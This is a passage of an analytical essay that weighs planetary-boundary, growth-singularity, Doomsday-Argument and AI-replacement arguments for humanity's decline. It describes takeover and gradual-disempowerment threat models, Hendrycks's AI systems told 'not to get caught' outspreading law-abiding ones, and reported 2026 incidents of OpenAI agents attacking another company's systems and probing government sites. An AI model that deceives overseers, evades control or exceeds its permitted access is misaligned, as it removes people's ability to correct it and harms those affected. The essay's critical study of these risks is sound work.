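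Researchers who study planetary boundaries measure the Earth's condition directly and do not predict a date for collapse. Since 2009 they have tracked nine processes that keep the planet much as it has been for the past 11,700 years. For each process, they set a level beyond which the risk of large and lasting change rises. The Planetary Health Check (2026), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, finds that people have crossed seven of these levels.

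According to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, four of the seven crossed boundaries are in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to the living world, disruption of nutrient cycles, and synthetic substances such as plastics. The other three, land use, fresh water and ocean acidity, are at increasing risk. Ozone and airborne particles are still within safe limits globally, though particles exceed them in regions such as South Asia.

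This is strong evidence that overshoot has begun, but much weaker evidence of collapse. NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn* explains that crossing a boundary does not necessarily mean immediate catastrophe. Researchers put the boundary for carbon dioxide at 350 parts per million, which the atmosphere passed in the late 1980s. It now contains about 425, and the world economy has grown severalfold since then. This combination should appear in the early decades of overshoot, but it would also appear if people could live beyond the boundary with some harm.

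The ecological footprint expresses overshoot as one number. Naudé cites an estimate that people use resources as if they had 1.7 Earths. But about 60 per cent of the footprint is the forest needed to absorb carbon dioxide. Without that part, people would be using about 0.7 Earths, so on this measure a change of energy supply could end the overshoot. It would not bring back lost species or clean up plastics, neither of which the footprint counts.

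### Growth that needs ever faster innovation

In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues found that large cities produce more per person than small ones. A typical measure of income or invention rises with population N as N^β, with β around 1.15, so a city with twice the population of another produces about 11 per cent more per person. The quantity of roads and cables grows more slowly than population because people in large cities share them.

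To turn this into a theory of growth, they divided a city's income between upkeep, at a cost of R per resident, and growth, at a cost of E per additional resident:

dN/dt = (Y₀N^β − RN)/E

where Y₀ measures how productive the city is. If β is above 1, income per person rises as the city grows, so its growth rate rises as well. This is hyperbolic growth with b equal to β − 1, apart from upkeep. At 3 per cent growth and with upkeep ignored, the singular date is 1/(0.15 × 0.03), or 222 years, away.

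Resources run short before that date, and the same equation then produces decline instead of growth. Below a minimum population, income no longer covers upkeep, so the city shrinks, which lowers income per person further. With β at 1.15, a shortage that cuts productivity (Y₀) by 10 per cent doubles this minimum, so a city that was growing comfortably could start shrinking after a fairly small loss of income. Real cities don't behave quite like this. Detroit still exists after losing nearly two-thirds of its population since 1950.

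A major innovation, such as steam power or computers, can prevent the collapse by changing the constants and starting a new cycle. In Bettencourt and West's formula, the length of a cycle is proportional to N^(1−β), where N is the population at its start. If every cycle starts with ten times as many people as the last, and the cycles are otherwise comparable, a first cycle of 100 years is followed by cycles of 71, 50 and 35 years, and so on. Infinitely many of these cycles fit into about 340 years, so the innovations only postpone the singularity.

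But the equation does not require the cycles to be comparable. If each innovation also reduced Y₀/E by 29 per cent, the intervals would stay at 100 years. So whether each reset has to come sooner depends on what people invent.

*Asymptotic Burnout and Homeostatic Awakening* (Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett, 2022) applies this reasoning to whole civilisations. It argues that a civilisation burns out when it needs innovations faster than it can produce them, unless it has already given up growth for a steady state. Either outcome would explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, since those that survived would not spread across the galaxy. But the lack of signs is poor evidence for the theory, because intelligent life may be rare.

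Evidence from cities doesn't easily apply to the whole world. Bettencourt and West mostly compared different cities at the same time, which does not show that one city becomes more productive as it grows. Large cities attract ambitious workers and company headquarters from smaller ones and import their food and fuel, but the world has nowhere else to draw these from. Cities can also grow through migration even when residents have few children, while world population can grow only through births. The growth rate of world population has fallen since about 1970, whereas the equation predicts that it should rise.

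Even for cities, the singularity depends on the exact shape of the curve. In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, Cosma Shalizi (2011) found that American data fit a logarithmic rise in output per person about as well as the power law. If the rise is logarithmic, growth would follow Ord's equation dY/dt = Y log Y, which doesn't reach a singularity at any finite date. The theory is still useful as a warning that a growing system may depend on inventions nobody has made yet. But it can't be used to date a singularity for the whole planet, and Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052 came from different data and a different equation.

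### The comparison with cancer

Naudé also considers accelerating growth fatal, and compares the world economy since 1700 to a tumour. A cell turns cancerous only after several mutations, so the risk of cancer rises with age t roughly as t^k, where k depends on the number of mutations needed. He argues that the Industrial Revolution likewise needed about six hard steps, including a large population, useful knowledge, suitable institutions and cheap energy. After the last step, the economy grew like a tumour, and he expects it to reach a lethal size.

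The data don't support the six steps. When he fits a power of t to standard estimates of world output from year 1 to 1700, he gets a k of 0.6 instead of 6. He then calculates what output would have been if k were 6, and offers the result as a reconstruction of the historical figures. This reconstruction resembles the cancer curve because he assumed that k was 6, so the resemblance isn't evidence for the six steps.

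The value of k also depends on the year from which t is counted. If t starts at the origin of modern humans 300,000 years ago, output in AD 1 and AD 1700 implies a k of about 220. The cancer formula also gives the probability that a tumour appears, whereas output is the size of something that already exists, so there was no reason to expect the two to follow the same curve.

The remaining idea, that exponential growth inside a finite host must end, is true but doesn't require a comparison with cancer. The comparison also can't show where the limit is. Doctors know from experience that about a kilogram of tumour can kill a patient, but there is no similar evidence from other planets about how much economic growth is fatal. People also have at least some ability to agree to stop growing, which tumour cells lack.

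### The Doomsday Argument

Naudé estimates how long humanity has left using the Doomsday Argument, which uses no ecological data. About 117 billion people have been born so far. If your place in the order of all human births is effectively random, there is an even chance that you are in the second half. The total would then be less than 234 billion, leaving fewer than 117 billion births to come, which would take less than 873 years at 134 million births a year.

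Oddly, falling birth rates make the calculated date later. If world population shrinks to 2.9 billion by 2200 and then stays there, there will be about 32 million births a year, and the date moves to about 5475. Naudé calculates that humanity could last another 10,000 years at about 12 million births a year. The date moves because the calculation assumes a fixed total number of births, which takes longer to reach when people have fewer children. But the argument gives only an even chance that the total will be below a certain number, and does not show how fewer births would affect that chance.

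Later in the same paper, he treats falling fertility as a sign of approaching extinction. He extrapolates a decline in sperm counts to 2130, by when he expects reproduction without medical help to be unlikely. Falling fertility therefore hastens extinction in this calculation but postpones it in the earlier one, and only in this one is it a cause.

He also applies the method to industrial civilisation, which he dates from 1700. If 2026 is a random moment in its history, there is a 95 per cent chance that it has between 8 and about 12,700 years left. Anyone who had used the same rule in 1705 would have predicted its end by 1900. A few observers near the start will inevitably be wrong, but the example shows that the rule uses no information about coal, climate or soil.

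Some physicists and philosophers reject the argument for a deeper reason. Naudé mentions Ken Olum's reply that your existence is also evidence for a larger human total, since a history with more people has more chances to include you. Suppose the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Finding yourself among the first 200 billion favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000, but existing at all favours the larger total by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

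Even if the Doomsday Argument is sound, it doesn't favor ecological collapse over a peaceful takeover by machines or altered descendants, because human births would end in either case.

### Machine industry without a living planet

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described how automated companies could destroy human life without any of them intending to. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), companies replace their managers and then most other staff with AI because their competitors do the same. They trade more and more with each other, forming a "production web" that mines, builds and sells faster than people can follow. The companies gradually use up resources that people need to survive but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

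Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*, studied a more extreme case, in which microscopic machines turn living matter into copies of themselves. He found that heat limits their speed. If they released about 100 megajoules per kilogram processed and warmed the planet by about 4 °C, they would take around 20 months to consume the biosphere.

His result is easy to check with the radiation formula used for waste heat. Warming the Earth by 4 °C takes about 6,900 TW. Over 20 months, that is enough to process about 3.6 trillion tonnes, somewhat more than the roughly 2 trillion tonnes that all living things weigh. Machines that finished in two months would release heat ten times as fast, at more than half the rate at which Earth absorbs sunlight. Satellites would detect them.

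Both scenarios rest on premises about motive, control and substitutes.

| Premise | Critch's companies | Freitas's machines | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Competition rewards production whatever it destroys | A designer makes a mistake or wants to do harm | Human owners and customers want to stay alive, and ordinary industry has little reason to build machines that eat living things |
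| Control | People can't follow or stop the web | Copies multiply before anyone responds | Loss of farmland is visible for years, and rapid copying gives off detectable heat |
| Substitutes | Machines can do without what people need | Living matter supplies material and energy | Machines could use rock and sunlight, and people could make food and water industrially |

The objection about motive is strong as long as people own the companies and the AI systems do what their owners want. Each owner may still gain from pollution that harms everybody, but governments have often solved that problem by regulation. Critch's scenario therefore depends mostly on whether people would still have the power to object once industry no longer needed them.

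His examples also differ greatly in plausibility. Oxygen is the least likely to run out. The air contains about 1,200 trillion tonnes of it, and burning 5 trillion tonnes of carbon, Naudé's figure for all remaining fossil fuels, would use only about 13 trillion. Farmland is the most likely, since solar panels could compete for it within a decade of full automation.

People could survive the loss of farmland if somebody made their food in factories. If bacteria fed with electricity turned a tenth of the energy into food, feeding eight billion people would take about 10 TW. That is more than half of all the energy people use today, but only 0.2 per cent of the 5,100 TW at which waste heat alone would warm the planet by 3 °C. An automated economy could easily supply that much. People would starve only if they couldn't pay for the food or make anyone provide it.

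Freitas's scenario needs a machine that nobody has built. Living things are already self-copying machines that eat other living things, and after billions of years of evolution none has consumed the biosphere. An engineered machine might still do so, because evolution has produced only some of the possible designs, but the history of life suggests that competition, scattered nutrients and defences would slow such a machine down.

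### Which collapse would come first

The three arguments have different consequences for a post-human transition.

| Cause of collapse | When it would happen | Effect on the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot by ordinary industry | 2024–2030 or around 2040 in versions of World3 | Prevents it, or delays it for a long time |
| Innovation that can't keep up | Shortly before a singular date, if there is one | May interrupt it at any stage |
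| Machine industry that damages what people need | After machines can run industry alone | Follows from it |

The three arguments can't just be added together. If overshoot wrecks the economy in the 2030s, there may be no automated industry to take farmland in the 2050s. Forecasts for advanced AI run from 2028 to 2050 or later, so even someone who trusts World3's date of 2040 can't tell which would come first. A collapse caused by failed innovation is harder to place in this sequence. It could come before the transition and leave human survivors to start again, or it could come after the transition, when machines already ran civilisation.

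### Whether faster technology would repair the damage

Optimists reply that a richer and more inventive economy could repair the environmental damage it causes. World3 partly supports them, because exceptionally fast innovation prevents collapse in its technology scenario. Output still declines, since the new technology takes resources away from farming, health and education. The scenario also assumes that people share the technology with countries that can't pay for it.

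Total damage is output multiplied by damage per unit of output, so it falls only if innovation more than offsets growth. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and innovation cuts the damage per unit by 4 per cent, total damage falls by about 1 per cent a year. Explosive growth would require much faster cuts, just as it would in energy use. AI might speed up clean technology enough, but it would have to do so for every serious kind of damage.

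Experience so far gives the optimists limited support. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* reports that only ozone and airborne particles have improved over the past decade, while the seven processes beyond their boundaries are at their worst recorded levels. The ozone layer began to recover after governments banned the chemicals that destroyed it. The recovery required both the ban and the substitutes that manufacturers had found. Cleaner air has also exposed part of the warming, which some of the particles had been masking by reflecting sunlight.

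A large automated economy could nevertheless repair some damage that today's economy can't. Lowering carbon dioxide in the air from 425 to 350 parts per million would mean removing about 600 billion tonnes, plus roughly the same amount again because the oceans would release part of what they had absorbed. At 2 megawatt-hours a tonne, this would take about 15 years' worth of the world's current energy use. An economy with 16 times today's energy supply could do it in about nine years using a tenth of that supply.

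Extinct species and the ice sheets would be much harder to restore than carbon dioxide levels. Even for carbon dioxide, the owners of the machines would have to want the old climate back. People who farm or live near the coast have an obvious reason to want it, but a company whose factories work just as well in a warmer world does not, unless somebody pays or forces it to help.

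## From unnecessary to replaced

Under the first four premises, people have no work and are perhaps poor and short of farmland. The last premise adds that they lose control of civilisation and then their place in it. That loss doesn't follow from being unnecessary, since small children and retired people do no paid work and usually come to no harm. Relying on machines is also different from losing control to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to recover it. By that definition, people could be disempowered while still numerous and prosperous.

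### The missing premises

To get from "unnecessary" to "replaced", the argument needs at least four more claims.

1. People with power look after everyone else mainly because they need them.
2. Machines take over the work of soldiers, police and officials as well as factory and office work.
3. Firms and states that keep people in charge lose to those that don't, and nobody can stop the contest.
4. The winners use up things that people need to live.

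The first two claims are about bargaining power. Suppose a government has an income of 100 a year, a general strike would cost it 60, and ending the strike by force would cost it 40. If it cared only about its income, it would concede up to 40, because force would be cheaper than conceding more. If machines produced most of its income and a strike cost it only 5, it would concede at most 5. If automated police could end a strike at a cost of 1, it would concede at most 1, even if people still did most of the work.

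Rulers and owners may also be kind, and feeding and housing people would be cheap. By Binder's figures, heat and land limit an economy on Earth to about eight doublings. An economy of that size could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American for roughly 4 per cent of its output. Keeping the planet cool would mean giving up much more. A nuclear-powered economy that stopped at 3 °C of warming could use less than a third of the energy it could use at 10 °C. So the fourth claim is more believable for the climate than for food, at least until industry can move into space.

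### Descendants and competitors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined machines replacing humans without a fight. In *Mind Children* (1988), excerpted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, he argues that human culture already depends heavily on libraries and computers as well as genes. He expected that once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture could continue without human bodies, and humanity's "artificial progeny" would take over. The Futurist (1999), describing his later book *Robot*, reported that people could begin a long retirement on wealth provided by robots as early as 2050, though perhaps with the status of animals in a nature reserve.

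Moravec's comparison with children assumes that machines would look after people, which he needs to show. Children often look after their parents out of love, and they need the same air and food. Machines might have neither reason to protect people's surroundings. A nature reserve also lasts only as long as somebody with power values it more than other uses of the land.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a reason to expect less considerate successors. Natural selection requires that versions vary, that new versions resemble earlier ones, and that some versions are copied more than others. AI systems can meet all three conditions. Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their systems not to break the law, and others telling theirs not to get caught. Systems told not to get caught have more options, so they do slightly better and more firms copy them.

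Suppose the less scrupulous kind starts as 1 per cent of all systems and spreads 10 per cent faster than the others in each generation. It reaches half of the total after about 48 generations. That is 24 years if a generation lasts six months, but only 11 months if it lasts a week.

However, people choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose dogs, and breeders have produced many gentle dogs. Hendrycks points out that a system may spread because it only appears useful, so buyers' choices protect them only against faults they can detect. He also defines "selfish" very broadly, as behaviour that spreads a system at other people's expense, with or without intent. He gives the example of an AI that takes someone's job, but a combine harvester would also fit this definition. Selection may well favour machines that are selfish in this sense, but the danger comes from the narrower group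 that deceive people or resist control.

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers what would be left if such competition continued for long enough. In one scenario, minds hand their thinking over to specialised modules until the world is full of intelligent activity but nobody is conscious. In another, conscious minds survive but work all the time, because play, humour and love no longer help them compete. Bostrom argues that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such outcomes.

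Growth on Earth may end too soon for this kind of selection to get far. Suppose two equally rich groups of minds compete. The first reinvests everything and grows at Binder's rate of 0.59 a year, while the second spends a tenth of its income on music and grows at 0.53. After about ten years, when growth on Earth stops, the second group still has 55 per cent as much wealth as the first. It could lose the rest later through takeovers or war, or if growth continued in space.

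Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at Warwick University in the 1990s, thought capitalism would get rid of people. In his account, profits pay for machines, machines raise profits, and competition replaces whatever slows this cycle down, including human beings. In his essay *Meltdown* (1994), he wrote that nothing human will make it out of the near future.

Firms replace slow clerks with fast computers, but so far the profit has belonged to people or to organisations that people run. These owners would have to lose their property, or stop controlling it, before the cycle could continue without them. Land writes about capital as if it had purposes of its own, which makes this step easy to miss.

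### How control could slip away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system turning against them. People steer institutions deliberately, such as by voting, boycotting and striking. Institutions also serve people because they can't run without them. Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output and workers' pay about 60 per cent, so most firms sell to people and rely on their work. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order. Culture has depended on people too, since ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities.

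If AI systems did all this work, people would also find it harder to steer the economy deliberately. When households do 70 per cent of the spending, a boycott by a tenth of them can remove 7 per cent of sales, but if they did only 5 per cent, it would remove 0.5 per cent.

Solving the problem in one institution can make it worse in another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could afford to live, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that any rule requiring human involvement reduces the gains from AI, and that the larger the reduction, the stronger the incentive to evade the rule.

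They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Their example of the first is Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but have little influence within modern states. Relative disempowerment becomes absolute only if something else happens, such as people being outbid for land and energy.

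Kulveit and colleagues quote a much more specific forecast by Critch, who wrote the production-web story. He gave a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually hand over the Earth to AI and die out as a result, most likely between 2030 and 2040. If this outcome requires all four missing claims, each has to be about 84 per cent likely, given the earlier ones. That seems too confident, because no ruler has ever managed without people.

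Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* feedback always makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause political conflict before the technology itself arrives, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail. Public opposition has stopped useful technology before. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, although they still worked. But China went on building reactors, and a government that feared unrest over AI might respond by buying automated police.

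### Horses, oil states and rentiers

History offers three cases of what happens to those whose work others no longer need.

| Case | What they owned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | Nothing | American numbers fell by almost 90 per cent in 45 years |
| Citizens of oil states | Homes and savings, but not the oil | Some live well, but often with little political power |
| Rentiers, who live on rent, interest or dividends | Land, shares or bonds | They keep an income as long as the law protects it |

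The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Binder recalls that Leontief expected human workers to suffer a similar fate. But unlike horses, whose owners decided how many to breed, people can own land and vote for parties that promise to protect them. They may not vote for their own economic protection, however. *What is Work For?* (2026) notes that people exposed to automation seem to turn towards right-wing populist parties, which often don't support wider welfare payments.

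Governments with oil money show what can happen to people who do have legal rights. Kulveit and colleagues explain that these governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, while citizens who pay no tax tend to participate less in politics. Binder warns that full automation could make every state a petrostate. Norway is an encouraging exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, and its government still relies on taxpayers with ordinary jobs. Even a harsh oil state needs human guards, who may change sides, but a fully automated state would not need them.

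*Position* (2026) urges governments to tax the use of AI while they still have reasons to care about citizens. Acting early would help because citizens still have bargaining power, but a government that later stopped needing them could repeal the tax.

Rentiers do the best of the three, but their position can erode. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. The same could happen to ordinary savers. If a family spent most of its returns so that its wealth grew by 2 per cent a year while the economy grew by 30 per cent, it would be about 50 per cent richer after 20 years, but its share of total wealth would have fallen by more than 99 per cent. It would then struggle to outbid machine owners for land.

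People who own shares in the machines would at first live off the income from them, and everyone else would be more like the citizens of an oil state. Both groups would depend on whoever commanded the machines that enforced the law. Police officers and judges protect other people's property partly because they own things themselves and hope to draw a pension, and machines would have no such stake. People would be in the horses' position only if no human controlled the machines any longer.

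### Growth without customers

If people own the machines, growth may stop well before it crowds anyone out. Factories need customers, and once households have all the goods they want, another factory would lose money, so no one would have a reason to build it. On this view, an economy that serves people would level off and leave them their farmland.

Governments and companies may also keep building because they fear each other. At the height of the Second World War, the United States devoted about two-fifths of its output to the war and rationed many consumer goods. A country that reinvested everything its machines made would soon outproduce an equal rival that reinvested half, so a government might feel unsafe letting its citizens consume half.

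Nuclear weapons could weaken this pressure. Britain and France produce far less than the United States or China, but nobody is likely to invade them. A country that could reliably retaliate might let a rival outgrow it, unless it thought automated defences would eventually stop its missiles.

Growth driven by rivalry would still serve somebody's wishes, even if only those of a few rulers. For the economy to grow without serving any human wishes, machines would have to be the customers. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which robots become legal persons, earn money and buy most of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues mention a related idea from the essayist Scott Alexander, in which automated companies form a self-sufficient part of the economy. Under present law, both scenarios would require direct or indirect human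 owners, but owners who stopped supervising their companies would hardly affect what those companies did.

### From prediction to approval

Some writers also welcome the outcome described so far. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests they were lucky to belong to the last generation that needs to think about having children biologically, because people could now upload their minds instead.

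Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, tries to base such approval on physics. In its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, that matter supplied with energy can arrange itself to absorb and use up more of it. They infer that the universe favours futures that capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy, or disorder. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as successive examples of this.

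The physics supports much less than this. The notes appeal to a theorem that compares a process with its exact reverse:

probability of the process / probability of its reverse = e^(S/k)

where S is the entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. This explains why a broken egg doesn't put itself back together. It gives no odds on whether somebody will drop the egg, boil it or let it hatch. To compare different outcomes, physicists also need to know how easily each can come about. Nor does faster entropy production favour intelligence in particular, since a forest fire uses up stored energy much faster than a growing forest does.

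Even if the prediction were right, approving of the outcome would need a separate argument. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* moves from prediction to approval in a single sentence, which gives e/acc the goal of both acknowledging the process and helping to accelerate it. The notes first describe matter as capturing free energy and converting it to entropy, but when they later urge readers to follow the "will of the universe", they describe civilisation as converting free energy to "utility". Unlike entropy, which is a physical quantity, utility depends on what somebody finds useful. One reader replied by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the patient's decaying body will nourish new life.

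The spread of farming shows that a process can win a competition while making the competitors' lives worse. The skeletons of many early farmers suggest that they were shorter and less healthy than the hunters and gatherers before them, but farming still spread because it fed more people per hectare.

Hendrycks and the e/acc notes draw opposite conclusions from the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts faster when its members vary more. Hendrycks cites it as a reason for alarm about competing AI systems, while the notes cite it as a reason to leave competition alone. They disagree about whether the winners would be worth having, which the theorem can't settle. Bostrom similarly warns against the word "progress" because it implies that greater technical ability makes things better.

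A better case for welcoming machine successors assumes that they would be conscious, happy and far more numerous than people. Somebody who cared equally about all minds might then prefer them. But e/acc and Bostrom disagree about whether they would be conscious. The notes claim that unconscious intelligence would lose out to conscious intelligence, while Bostrom feared that competition might eliminate consciousness. Neither view rests on evidence from machines. Even happy successors could exist alongside people, so the case for creating them isn't automatically a case for letting people disappear.

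Unlike the e/acc writers, Land doesn't promise that the process will benefit people. He mostly describes it from capital's side, with little concern for what people want. But the e/acc notes share his view of capitalism as a form of intelligence, and Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* points out that they refer to his founding text on accelerationism. Many e/acc supporters seem to want something more ordinary. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes one who tells readers to "just build", whether that means a company, a spaceship or a family.

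### Law, obedient machines and restraint

People could also use the law to avoid being replaced. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers the fear of gradual disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, robot voters outnumber human ones, but people can prevent that by not giving robots the vote. Enforcement is a more serious problem. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because officials and soldiers stop obeying, and if machines do those jobs, the outcome depends on whose orders the machines follow.

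Reliable machines could strengthen the law. An automated police force that refused illegal orders would protect voters better than many human forces do. But AI systems that serve their owners faithfully will also pursue those owners' rivalries. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from what people want even if every system does exactly what it was told. They suggest giving people AI delegates to represent them in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. These delegates might help people reach agreements they could not reach alone, but only if poorer people's delegates were about as capable as those of large companies.

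The remaining possibility is to slow down. Bostrom conjectures that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain every important capability technology can provide, but he adds that having a capability doesn't mean using it. Moravec wrote that people can choose goals and help guide evolution, which fits poorly with the idea that replacement is inevitable.

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a company can briefly pause training. After its agents attacked another company's systems in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began releasing the new model six days later. It paused training again in late September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

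Longer pauses are harder when rivals keep going. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on pace, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

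Governments have done less. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary and has no legal force. CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (September 2026) describes a new channel between the United States and China, but neither country has agreed to slow down. That month, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

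These events are weak evidence against the claim that nobody can stop the contest. In an economy that doubled every year, a two-week pause would leave a country about 3 per cent behind its rivals, while a two-year pause would leave it with a quarter of their output. OpenAI's pauses also followed alarming incidents, and relative disempowerment might never produce such an incident, because output would be rising and most people would be getting richer.
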